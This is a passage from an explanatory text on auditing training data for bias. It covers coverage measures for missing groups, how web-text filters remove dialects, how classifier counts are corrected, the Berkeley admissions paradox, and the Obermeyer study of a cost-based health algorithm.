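The measure's main advantage is that the number of records it needs grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. For total variation and several other common distances, that number can grow exponentially. Němeček and colleagues tested this on ten datasets from US census surveys, including comparisons between pairs of states such as Hawaii and Maine. They recalculated each distance on samples ranging from 1,000 records to the full dataset. Their measure stabilized quickly as the samples grew, while total variation and the Wasserstein distances stabilized slowly. Maximum mean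 discrepancy, another distance, did about as well as their measure, but it does not identify a group that an auditor could recruit.

Their mathematical guarantee is much looser than these results. With p yes-or-no attributes and N records in the smaller dataset, the true discrepancy exceeds the measured one by at most

4 × √[(2p + ln(2/δ)) / 2N]

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For 14 attributes, 10,000 records and 95% confidence, this margin is about 16 percentage points. It falls to under 3 points with 380,000 records, roughly the size of their largest dataset.

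A more serious limitation is that the measure uses percentage-point differences, which are always small for small groups. If Asian people made up 6% of the reference population for the table of 1,000 people, the sample's 2.4% would be a difference of only 3.6 points, even though 60% of the expected records would be missing. A five-point excess of men would count as a larger distortion. The measure helps find large distortions, but auditors still need ratios and coverage to find small groups that are under-represented.

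Matilla, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *humancompatible.detect*, turned the method into a free Python toolkit that can compare any two tables with the same columns, or the people a model accepts with those it rejects. In one artificial example, approval rates were equal across races and across age bands but low for young people of one race, and the toolkit correctly identified that group. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) builds on the same measure. It also describes an alternative that uses prior assumptions to steady the estimates for small groups, but this requires evaluating every group and still suffers from sparse data.

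### Age, income and other continuous attributes

Pattern search requires categories, so an auditor has to divide age into bands. These bands can separate people of almost the same age. If "young" ends at 35, a 36-year-old is counted with people of 80 but not with the many 35-year-olds in the data.

Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, count similar people instead. They rescale each attribute from 0 to 1, then choose a radius ρ and a minimum number of records k. A person is covered if at least k records lie within distance ρ. If ages range from 18 to 98, a radius of 0.05 is four years. With k = 30, a 36-year-old is then covered if the dataset has at least 30 people aged 32 to 40. With two attributes, such as age and income, the radius defines a circle around each person.

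For two attributes, an auditor can map the uncovered region exactly by dividing the plane into cells so that all points in a cell have the same k nearest records. A point is covered if all k of those records are within a chosen radius. With more attributes, exact mapping becomes impractical, so the auditor estimates the uncovered region from randomly chosen points.

Another approach is to divide continuous data into bins and run DeepDiver on the result. In a test on Danish road data, this wrongly labelled more than 58% of the uncovered points as covered, regardless of the number of bins. Finer bins improved the results at first, then made them worse.

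The share of possible value combinations that a dataset leaves uncovered can overstate how many real cases it misses. In a dataset of about half a million US flights, more than 98% of the possible combinations were uncovered. Yet when Asudeh and colleagues drew 200 random flights as a test, every one was covered, because real flights cluster around similar values. For data about people, the uncovered share of the population the model will be used on is therefore more informative than the uncovered share of possible combinations. A random draw from the development sample can't provide that figure if the model will be used on different people.

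The result also depends on the chosen radius. One suggestion is to adjust the radius until a set portion of the space, such as 10%, is uncovered. This is a sensible way to find the worst-covered regions, but it can't show whether the data are good enough, because the auditor has decided in advance how much of the space will count as uncovered.

### Where the thresholds come from

Any coverage result depends on the threshold. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish take their rule of thumb from the survey researcher Seymour Sudman, who advised having at least 20 to 50 people in each minor subgroup. They also mention the common rule of about 30, which comes from the central limit theorem, the result that averages of large enough samples follow a bell curve. Both rules are for estimating averages, and there is no general reason why 30 people should be enough for a model to learn how to combine many features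 to predict an outcome.

There was some support for the rule in the COMPAS data. Accuracy for Hispanic women began to level off when the training set contained around 40 of their records. However, the model used only four attributes, and the test group had only 20 women, so one changed prediction moved accuracy by five percentage points.

Other approaches tie the threshold to the model. According to *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025), developers usually set it after checking for overfitting (learning accidents of the training data) and underfitting (missing real patterns). Shahbazi and colleagues describe how Lees and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the number of training records each group needs, based partly on the model's complexity. This makes more sense than using one number for every model, but developers would have to recalculate the limit whenever they changed the model.

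Medical statisticians are developing more precise methods for setting sample size. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) base the sample size on Fisher's information, which measures how precisely data can determine a model's parameters. In a companion paper on models for continuous outcomes, Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) note that current guidelines aim to prevent overfitting and estimate population-level quantities accurately, but don't explicitly address the precision of predictions. A model can be precise on average and still give very uncertain predictions for patients in a small group.

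A threshold for training data also doesn't apply to testing, which may need far more people. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, estimates that reliably detecting a five-point gap takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, and its smallest intersectional group had 30. In practice, 20 to 50 is best treated as a minimum. A group below it deserves attention, but a group just above it may still have too few records.

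### What happened when part of a cat was missing

Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues used a picture of a cat to show why coverage matters. Models had to predict whether a point lay inside the cat's body or in the background. They trained the models on about 11,000 random points, each with its position and the correct answer, after removing all the points from a small patch around one ear. They repeated this with 30 datasets.

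The best model, a decision tree, had an overall false negative rate, the share of points on the cat that it assigned to the background, of under 5%. In the missing patch, the rate was 54%. With no examples of the ear, the model had joined the two nearest edges of the body and left the ear out. Putting the missing points back reduced the rate in the patch to below 2%, which confirms that the gap had caused the errors.

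Shahbazi and colleagues also report that when the missing patch was far from the cat's outline, the model's performance in the patch differed from its overall performance by only about 4%. Nothing changed within the patch, so the model could fill it in correctly from the surrounding points.

Both patches had lost all their points, so the number of records could not explain the difference in error. The error depended on whether the missing region followed the same pattern as the data around it. Likewise, if a missing group repays loans for much the same reasons as everyone else, a model trained without it may work well for that group. But if a steady salary predicts repayment for most applicants, and many people in the group are seasonal workers who repay reliably, the model may wrongly reject them.

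An auditor can't tell from the group's missing records which of these is true. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues therefore recommend treating low coverage as a warning, which people relying on the model can weigh against other knowledge. High coverage doesn't guarantee a fair model either, as the hiring model trained on prejudiced ratings showed.

An audit can also search the combinations for high error instead of low counts. Shahbazi and colleagues describe SliceFinder, a program that looks for large groups on which a trained model does significantly worse than on everyone else. Such a search would flag the ear and ignore the other patch if the test data included enough points from both. A similar program, DivExplorer, discards groups below a minimum size because their error rates are too noisy. An error search is therefore most likely to leave out the smallest groups, which a coverage search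 is designed to find.

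## Finding missing groups in images, speech and web text

A coverage search requires a group label for each record, but most of the data used to train modern models has none. LAION-400M, for example, contains about 400 million captioned pictures from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but no record of the sex or race of the people in them. An auditor can ask people about themselves, judge their group by appearance, or infer it from a stand-in such as country or dialect. Each method introduces errors, which can be larger than the shortage the auditor is looking for.

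### Self-reports and human judgement

Self-reports are the best evidence of who someone is, but collecting them usually requires building a new dataset. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) built *GeoDE* from 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, taken by people in six world regions, so they knew each picture's region from the start. LAION-400M, which was scraped from the web, is more than 6,000 times as large.

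Some existing data include self-reports. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out what their creators did and where they were based. They left out race and gender because fewer people mention them. People who don't mention an attribute aren't counted, and they may differ from those who do.

Human annotators can label the apparent attributes of people in images. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) had two people label apparent race in 648 pictures. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.654, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, so a count of Latino people would depend partly on who labeled the pictures. Even perfect agreement would only show how people look to annotators, which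 may not match how they identify.

### Checking coverage without labelling every picture

Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023), in *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, reduce the number of questions by asking about sets of pictures. A worker sees up to 50 pictures at once and answers whether any of them shows, for example, a woman. If the answer is no, the program discards the whole set. If it is yes, the program splits the set and asks about the halves. When the first half has no women, the second must have at least one, so the program splits it without asking. The program stops once the number of non-overlapping sets known to contain a woman reaches the coverage threshold, because the dataset then has at least that many women.

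They tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, with 1,522 photographs, 215 of them of women. Confirming that there were at least 50 women took 74 questions, compared with 342 when workers saw one photograph at a time. Only 1.36% of individual answers were wrong, and majority votes corrected them. It is doubtful that this saved human effort, though, because the first round alone showed workers all 1,522 photographs, whereas showing them one at a time required only 342.

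The method is more useful when a group is missing. A worker who sees one photograph at a time has to look at nearly all of a set of 3,000 to confirm that it has fewer than 50 women. When the set had 20 women, grouping the photographs reduced this to 221 questions.

### Correcting a classifier's count

A classifier can label millions of pictures cheaply, but even an accurate one can badly miscount a small group. Mousavi and colleagues ran DeepFace, a face-analysis program, on the 3,000 photographs that included 20 women. It was 96.5% accurate, yet only 8% of the people it labelled as women were women. These figures imply that it labelled about 100 people as women, of whom 8 were, and missed the other 12. An auditor who relied on these labels and required at least 50 women would have wrongly concluded that the dataset had enough.

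Such errors can distort a group's estimated share. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of a group's members and wrongly assigns 5% of everyone else to the group. The table shows the resulting estimates for 10,000 photographs.

| True share | Members found | Others wrongly included | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 12.5% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 20% |
| 40% | 3,200 | 300 | 35% |

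A classifier that misses a fifth of a group can still overestimate the group's size. In the first row, it wrongly adds more people than it misses, although in the last row it underestimates the group. Small groups are especially prone to overestimation because there are so many people outside them to mislabel.

An auditor who knows the error rates can correct the estimate. Let p be the true share, q the estimated share, s the proportion of members the classifier finds, and f the proportion of non-members it wrongly includes. Then

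q = s × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (s − f).

For the first row, this gives (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10, the true share. With several groups, the auditor needs a table of how often the classifier mistakes each group for every other group.

The error rates have to come from hand-labelled examples, which adds uncertainty. If the 5% comes from 20 mistakes among 400 non-members, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.3% to 7.6%. The corrected share could then range from about 12% at the lowest error rate to 7% at the highest.

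Using error rates measured on another dataset can give a much worse estimate. On a different set of faces, DeepFace found about half the women and mislabelled about 0.2% of the men, compared with 3% of the men in the set of 3,000. An auditor who applied the rates from the different set to the set of 3,000 would estimate that it had about 190 women instead of 20. The hand-labelled examples should therefore be a random sample of the dataset being audited.

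### Who is in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues used classifiers to audit LAION-400M. Software first located the people in each picture. Three vision-language models then labelled a sample, and the researchers trained their classifiers almost entirely on examples where all three models agreed. The classifiers labelled 199.9 million people, about 42% as men and 35% as women. They labelled about 28% as White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. More than half of the people had no clear race label, so White people made up over half of those with one.

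The gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on held-out pictures, and the race classifier was 87.4% accurate. Those pictures had also passed the agreement test, so they were probably easier than most. The gender classifier was 95% and 90% accurate on two outside datasets.

The race classifier's errors are unlikely to account for a fourfold difference between the counts of White and Black people. The counts for small groups, such as Southeast Asian people, are less certain, since mislabelling even a few per cent of White people could change them considerably. A better classifier might not help much, because this one's labels already agreed with the human annotators' labels almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

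### Where the pictures come from

Country is often easier to infer than race. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and surrounding text to locate pictures in ImageNet, then a standard training set for image recognition. Of the pictures they could locate, about 45% were from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, although China and India together had more than a third of the world's people. In another dataset, Open Images, 32% of the located pictures were from the United States. The researchers could locate only about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images, and a smaller proportion of those in ImageNet, so the true shares may differ.

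To see how a shortage of pictures from some countries affected recognition, researchers asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures from their own communities. A model trained on ImageNet tended to mistake the bridegrooms in them for chain mail, a kind of armour. Models trained on Open Images recognised bridegrooms less consistently in pictures from Ethiopia and Pakistan than in those from the United States and Australia. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone* found a similar pattern for household objects. Commercial services were 15 to 20 percentage points less accurate at recognising them in Somalia or Burkina Faso than in the United States. Models may have done worse because they had seen too few pictures from poorer countries, but these comparisons can't prove it, because the pictures could also differ in difficulty.

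Auditors of newer datasets have used the places named in captions to measure geographic representation. According to *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), the United States accounts for 13.6% of the captions with an identifiable country in DataComp1B, 16.3% in COYO-700M and 21.2% in RedCaps. These figures are not evidence of progress since ImageNet, because the method is different. They may also undercount the United States, since Americans writing for other Americans may not mention their country.

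Iceland has only about 400,000 people, but it came first in another dataset, CC12M, with 10.2%, just ahead of the United States. The paper suggests that repeated content or the way the data were collected may be responsible. A caption that mentions Iceland could easily belong to a tourist's photograph.

Caption language also affects which countries appear. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that English captions over-represented the United States, Britain and Canada, while Japan was the most common country in Japanese captions. But language is a poor substitute for country, since a Spanish dataset could come entirely from Spain. *AtlasNLP* (2026) looked for language datasets for combinations of country and task. For 79.2% of these combinations, it found no dataset with a documented link to the country.

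Speech datasets have similar gaps. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites Longpre and colleagues' audit of text, speech and video datasets. On average, less than 0.2% of the data came from South America, which has about 5% of the world's people.

### How web text disappears before training

Developers of language models usually start with a web crawl, keep pages in the languages they want, and remove pages they consider low-quality or offensive. Each step can leave out more of some people's writing than others'.

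C4 is a collection of English web text used to train the T5 language models. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) traced how 1.1 billion English pages were cut to 365 million. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses from C4, 51.3% of the pages were on servers in the United States. Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers, had 0.03% as many pages as the United States. Server location is a rough guide to where writers live, because people in Nigeria can publish on American servers.

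The last step removed every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, such as "sex". Dodge and colleagues used a dialect classifier to compare the pages before and after this step. It removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It also removed harmless pages, including some about same-sex marriage.

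Language identification happens earlier, when a program estimates how likely a page is to be in a given language and developers discard pages below a cut-off, which was 99% for C4. *What Language is This?* (2026) explains that such programs make more mistakes on closely related languages, such as Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, because they share most of their spelling. *CommonLID* (2026), a test on human-labelled web text in 109 languages, found that earlier tests had overestimated accuracy for many of those languages.

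Filtering can remove even pages written in English. Lucy and colleagues applied ten language and quality filters to web pages that had already passed a looser test for English. One language filter, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed languages, while others were in English but had many local names. Pages from Asia still received the lowest language scores after the researchers adjusted for topic and length.

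Quality filters typically favour text that resembles a chosen reference collection. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from ordinary crawled text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter, applied it to 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers, and compared the average scores of 968 schools with local statistics.

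The filter gave higher scores to schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. A one-point rise in the average quality score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was associated with a county population 14 percentage points more urban, 17 percentage points more adults with degrees, or home values twice as high. These effects are modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The filter also gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sources.

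Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's economic output and the quality scores of its pages. Most filters kept pages by individuals more often than pages by organisations, and a page's topic often mattered more than where its author lived. Quality filters therefore don't simply favour the wealthy, but a filter that favours news sites over home-repair sites will also keep more text by journalists than by home inspectors.

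### Audits of more recent corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of training text for African American Language, their term for the variety of English many Black Americans speak. Its share of documents ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, to 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. C4 had about 0.07%, and would have had only 0.11% without its list of banned words. The list made the shortage worse, but most of it must have come from what people publish on the open web or from the other steps in building C4.

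These figures come from the same kind of dialect classifier that Dodge and colleagues used. Deas and colleagues found that it was often wrong. Three native speakers checked a sample of documents from C4 and found features of the dialect in 45% of texts that the classifier gave a 50% to 60% probability of being in the dialect, but in only 23% of those it put above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The speakers saw only texts that the classifier had selected, so the number it missed is unknown and the count can't be fully corrected.

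This also weakens the evidence about filters. Deas and colleagues found that 13 of 16 automated filters were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream White English. They chose texts with a classifier probability of at least 80%, the range in which the classifier did worst on C4, so some of the difference may come from filters correctly removing junk. The same problem may have inflated the 42% removal rate for C4.

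Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied text about groups, regardless of who wrote it. They took 72,659 Common Crawl sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. A list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Because every sentence had already been flagged, these percentages are not removal rates for ordinary text. A list of slurs flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences that mentioned cisgender people, so the disparity depends on the filter.

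In a sample of 500 sentences, two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure may overstate how often the filters are wrong.

Developers have good reasons to filter data. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German language models did better when trained for several passes over a small, strictly filtered collection than for one pass over a larger, less strictly filtered one. But *FineVision* (2025) cites work by Pouget and colleagues in which keeping only English captions improved image models' scores on Western-centred tests but made the models worse for under-represented socioeconomic groups.

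### What outsiders cannot check

Deas and colleagues could not examine the training data for GPT-4o or Llama 3 because the developers had not released it. Without the data, an outsider can't count how often each group appears or hand-label a sample to correct a classifier's errors. Testing the finished model may show that it handles a dialect badly, but it can't show whether the web crawl missed that dialect or a filter removed it.

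A published dataset doesn't show what filtering removed. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's banned-word filter because they had a version of the data from before that step. Outsiders can rebuild a filter from its description, as Gururangan and colleagues did, but Lucy and colleagues found some descriptions too vague to copy exactly. Lucy's team also had to test each filter separately, whereas developers apply several in a row, and the order can affect the result. To make these audits possible, developers would need to release the final data, the filters with their settings, and at least a random sample of what each step removed.

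### Should auditors label people by appearance?

Assigning race or gender from a photograph can itself do harm, because it treats identity as visible and mislabels people whose appearance doesn't match a category. Girrbach and colleagues used only male and female as gender categories for individuals, so their audit could not reveal a shortage of non-binary people. Others could also use race and gender classifiers for surveillance or profiling. For text, Dodge and colleagues called working out an author's identity "both infeasible and ethically questionable", and studied dialect instead.

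Girrbach and colleagues reply that models learn stereotypes from how people look, so perceived race and gender are relevant to finding those stereotypes. They describe their labels as perceptions, and share the labels and classifiers only on request and under conditions. They recommend that future datasets let people identify their own race and gender.

The reply is convincing for overall counts, since a severe shortage could go unnoticed without them. It is a weaker argument for storing a race label for each of 200 million people, most of whom presumably don't know they are in the dataset. A random sample would be enough to estimate the shares of large groups. For a small group, an auditor could use Mousavi and colleagues' method to establish that at least 50 members are present, then delete the workers' answers. The workers would still be judging by appearance, but no one would need to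 keep a label for every face.

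## Detecting past discrimination in records and their labels

Auditors also have to examine the labels in a dataset, because counting the people in it can't show whether the decisions recorded about them were fair. They can compare the outcomes recorded for each group, look for reasons that might explain a difference, and check the labels against a better measure of what they stand for.

### Gaps in the recorded outcomes

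The simplest check is to apply the scores used for the loan model to the labels before anyone trains a model. A group's *positive-label rate* is the share of its records with the favourable outcome. An auditor can subtract one group's rate from another's, or divide one by the other to get an impact ratio.

The best-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Module* on basic statistics, Berkeley admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44.3%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (34.6%). The gap is 9.7 percentage points, and the impact ratio is 0.78, just below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. With this many applicants, chance would typically produce a gap of about one point.

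These two numbers don't show why women did worse. *Conditional demographic disparity* is a measure that takes account of one possible reason, such as the department people applied to. It starts from the plain *demographic disparity* (DD), which for women is

DD = women's share of the refusals − women's share of the admissions.

A positive result means that women make up more of the refusals than of the admissions. The auditor then calculates the same figure within each department and averages the results, weighting each department by its number of applicants:

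CDD = Σ (nᵢ / n) × DDᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of applicants to department i and n is the total.

### Why the Berkeley gap disappeared

*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for Berkeley's six largest departments, based on a 1975 article by Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell.

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted |
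|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Women's overall admission rate was 15 percentage points lower than men's, yet their rate was higher than men's in four of the six departments and only slightly lower in the other two. More than half of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

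With all six departments combined, the demographic disparity is about 14 points. In department A, women were 6% of the refusals and 15% of the admissions, a disparity of −9 points. Averaging the disparities of the six departments gives a conditional disparity of about −2 points, which is in the opposite direction from the combined figure.

Freedman and colleagues make the same adjustment by giving each department the same weight for both sexes. The admission rate is then 39% for men and 43% for women, and they conclude that any bias was against men. But nearly all of the difference comes from department A, which had only 108 female applicants. Without that department, the weighted rates are both about 33%. It is safer to conclude that most of these departments treated the sexes about equally.

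Berkeley was never sued over these numbers, although people often say it was. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) reports that a search for the judge's opinion found no such case.

### Should the comparison adjust for department?

The argument for adjusting for department is that each department made its own decisions. A history committee can't admit someone who applied to study chemistry, so it is fair to judge it on how it treated the men and women who applied to history. Judging committees by the total for the whole university would also hold them responsible for which departments applicants chose.

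One objection to adjusting for department is that applicants' choices of department had causes too. In the early 1970s, far fewer women than men had the school mathematics that many science departments wanted. A university that gives fewer places to the subjects women apply for can also turn away a higher proportion of women, even if no admissions committee treats a woman unfairly. Adjusting for department hides this disparity.

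Adjusting for a factor such as job grade is most misleading when the same people control both that factor and the outcome. Suppose a company has 100 men and 100 women, and pays every senior employee $80,000 and every junior one $50,000. If 60 men but only 20 women are senior, men earn $12,000 more on average, even though the gap within each grade is zero. The zero gap would clear the company if it had promoted people fairly, but if managers had refused to promote women, adjusting for grade would hide the discrimination that caused the difference in average pay.

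An overall admission rate can also hide discrimination. Suppose one department admits 80% of men and 70% of women, and another admits 40% of men and 30% of women. If half of the men but three-quarters of the women apply to the first, the overall rate is 60% for both sexes, and an auditor who looked only at that rate would miss the 10-point gap in each department.

An auditor should therefore report both the unadjusted and adjusted figures and explain who controls the variable used for the adjustment. At Berkeley, the adjusted figure is good evidence about how the admissions committees treated women, but weak evidence about whether women had an equal chance of graduate study.

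The distinction also matters when training a model on such records, because removing a column that seems to explain a gap can make the model rely more on sex. If the developers include the department as a feature, an applicant's sex adds little to the prediction. Without the department, sex helps predict admission because men in the records got in more often, and the model can learn this pattern through proxies for sex.

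Men's and women's admission rates may differ because of their qualifications as well as the departments they apply to. *Female and Male Admission to Graduate School* (Maxwell and Jones, 1976) used two methods to adjust for qualifications in four programmes at the University of North Carolina. But an auditor can't keep adjusting for more factors, because the groups being compared become too small. Berkeley's department B had just 25 female applicants, and splitting them by grades and test scores would soon leave groups of one or two.

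### Situation testing

*Situation testing* finds a separate comparison for each person instead of using fixed groups. It is named after field experiments that send out pairs of people who differ in only one respect. An auditor working with old records has to find such pairs in the data.

An auditor can check a lender's records for discrimination against women by comparing each woman the lender refused with similar applicants. The auditor first chooses the facts that could properly affect the decision, such as income, debts and years in work, and rescales them so that a difference in income counts about as much as a difference in debt. For each refused woman, the auditor then finds the ten men and ten other women whose records are closest to hers. Suppose the lender approved eight of the men and four of the women. The difference is 40 percentage points, so an auditor who had set a limit of,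 say, 20 points would flag her refusal as possible discrimination.

A single flag is weak evidence. If the lender had ignored sex and approved 12 of these 20 people, chance would produce a gap of at least 40 points about one time in six. The auditor can learn more by counting the flags across all the women and comparing that total with the number that appear after randomly shuffling the recorded sexes and rerunning the test.

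The method assumes that the records include everything that legitimately influenced the decisions. If loan officers also saw bank statements that nobody kept, two people who look identical in the data may have looked different to the officer. The method also needs men with similar records and a good definition of "similar". Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) object in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness rules requiring similar treatment for similar people replace the hard question of what is fair with an equally hard question of how to measure similarity. If employers paid women less for the same work, a woman and a man with equal incomes are not equally capable, and matching them on income carries the employers' discrimination into the comparison.

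A real experiment avoids some of these problems because the researcher controls what differs. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) suggest showing health workers two patient profiles that are identical except for a name common among Americans of Chinese or African descent. Any difference in the recommendations would then be due to the name or to chance. Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, since a name is a small part of what ethnicity means in someone's life. Experiments also test today's decision-makers, but the labels in a dataset may be decades old.

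### Causal path analysis

*Causal path analysis* makes the disagreement about department explicit. The auditor draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For Berkeley, one path runs directly from sex to admission, and the other runs from sex to department and then to admission. The auditor then decides which path would be unfair, estimates the strength of each effect, and calculates how much of the gap each path accounts for.

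The six departments are enough for a rough version:

1. Men's actual admission rate was 44.5%.
2. If men had kept their own admission rates but applied to the same departments as women, 30.3% would have got in.
3. Women's actual rate was also 30.3%.

The path through department (step 1 to step 2) accounts for the whole 14-point gap, and the direct path (step 2 to step 3) accounts for almost none of it.

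The result depends on the order of the steps. If the auditor first keeps men's choice of departments but applies women's admission rates, men's rate rises from 44.5% to 51.5%. The direct path then favours women by 7 points, because department A has much more weight. Both calculations are correct, but they describe different applicants. The earlier one shows how the women who actually applied would have fared at men's admission rates, which is probably what someone investigating discrimination against women wants to know.

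Neither calculation is causal unless the diagram is right. The diagram assumes that nothing else affects both a person's choice of department and their chance of getting in. Suppose the 108 women who applied to department A were unusually well qualified, perhaps because weaker female students had been discouraged from applying. Their 82% admission rate might then be lower than the rate for men with the same records, and the direct path could include discrimination that these numbers don't show.

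Researchers can't tell from data alone which causal diagram is correct. Kusner and Loftus give the example of data on people's country of origin, religion, type of work and whether they obtained a visa. Without further assumptions, the same data could fit both a diagram in which religion affects the visa decision and one in which it doesn't. Researchers need experiments or knowledge from outside the dataset to choose between them. Loftus and colleagues add that claims about individuals, such as whether a particular woman would have been admitted if she were a man, rest on assumptions that no data can fully test.

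Sensitivity analysis is one partial remedy. The auditor calculates how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to overturn the result. If a small difference in qualifications would be enough, the result is weak evidence. The causal diagram is still useful when the auditor can't estimate every effect in it, because critics can point to the arrow they dispute.

### Outcome tests

An *outcome test* compares what happened to accepted people after the decision, whereas the methods so far compare people before it. If a lender held women to a stricter standard, the women who barely qualified should have repaid more often than the men who barely qualified. The auditor doesn't need to know whether refused applicants would have repaid, or to see everything the loan officers saw.

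The hard part is finding the people who only just qualified. Comparing averages for everyone the lender approved can give the wrong answer, as this invented example shows.

| Approved borrowers | With a 75% chance of repaying | With a 95% chance | Average repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 50 | 50 | 85% |
| 100 women | 80 | 20 | 79% |

The lender approved everyone whose chance of repayment was at least 70%, so both sexes faced the same standard. Among approved borrowers, women had a lower average repayment rate than men only because more of the men were far above the cut-off. Comparing the averages could therefore make it look as if the lender had been too generous to women.

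Debopam Bhattacharya, an economist at Cambridge, developed a test of admission standards designed to be valid even when researchers can't see everything about the applicants. He applied it to a British university where men and women were equally likely to get in, as were applicants from private and other schools, so a check of positive-label rates would have shown no difference. But the university held men to a higher standard than women, and private-school applicants to a slightly higher one than others.

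An outcome test also assumes that the outcome is fair. If a bank charges women higher interest rates, some will default on loans that they could have repaid at the rates men get, and the test will understate how strict the bank was with them.

### Checking a label against a better measure

Many labels are human judgements or substitutes for something nobody recorded. *Introduction* mentions a competition to build software that would score student essays as human graders do. Human graders are known to be prejudiced against some groups, and a program that matched their scores perfectly would reproduce that prejudice. Testing its accuracy would not reveal the problem, because human graders would also have scored the test essays.

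To check such a label, an auditor needs a second measure that is closer to what the label is supposed to capture. For the essays, this could be new grades from several people who don't know who wrote them. The auditor then checks whether one group's essays got better new grades than other essays with the same original grade, and whether one group's essays originally got lower grades than other essays with the same new grade. If the new grades are sound, a consistent difference is evidence of label bias.

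Regrading can be expensive, but a random sample may be enough. It is harder to establish that the new grades are better than the old ones. Graders who don't see a student's name may still guess the student's background from the vocabulary, and if they share the original graders' prejudices, the two sets of grades will agree because both are biased.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing time and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Because places are expensive, they use software to choose which patients to consider. By industry estimates, such software is applied to about 200 million people in the United States every year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one widely used algorithm. They had access to its inputs,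 its scores and the patients' later medical records, which outside researchers rarely get.

The study covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

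The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict the next year's medical costs, and the hospital treated the result as a measure of need. The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 the next year and White patients had costs of $4,995.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse test results for diabetes, blood pressure, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia. These tests are a useful check because the count of conditions depends partly on whether doctors have diagnosed them. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap is larger than one condition.

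The reverse comparison showed that, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. When the researchers held the specific illnesses constant, the difference was $1,144. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicted these costs perfectly would still have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

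To measure the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They compared a White patient just above the 97th percentile with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until patients on either side of that cutoff were equally healthy. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

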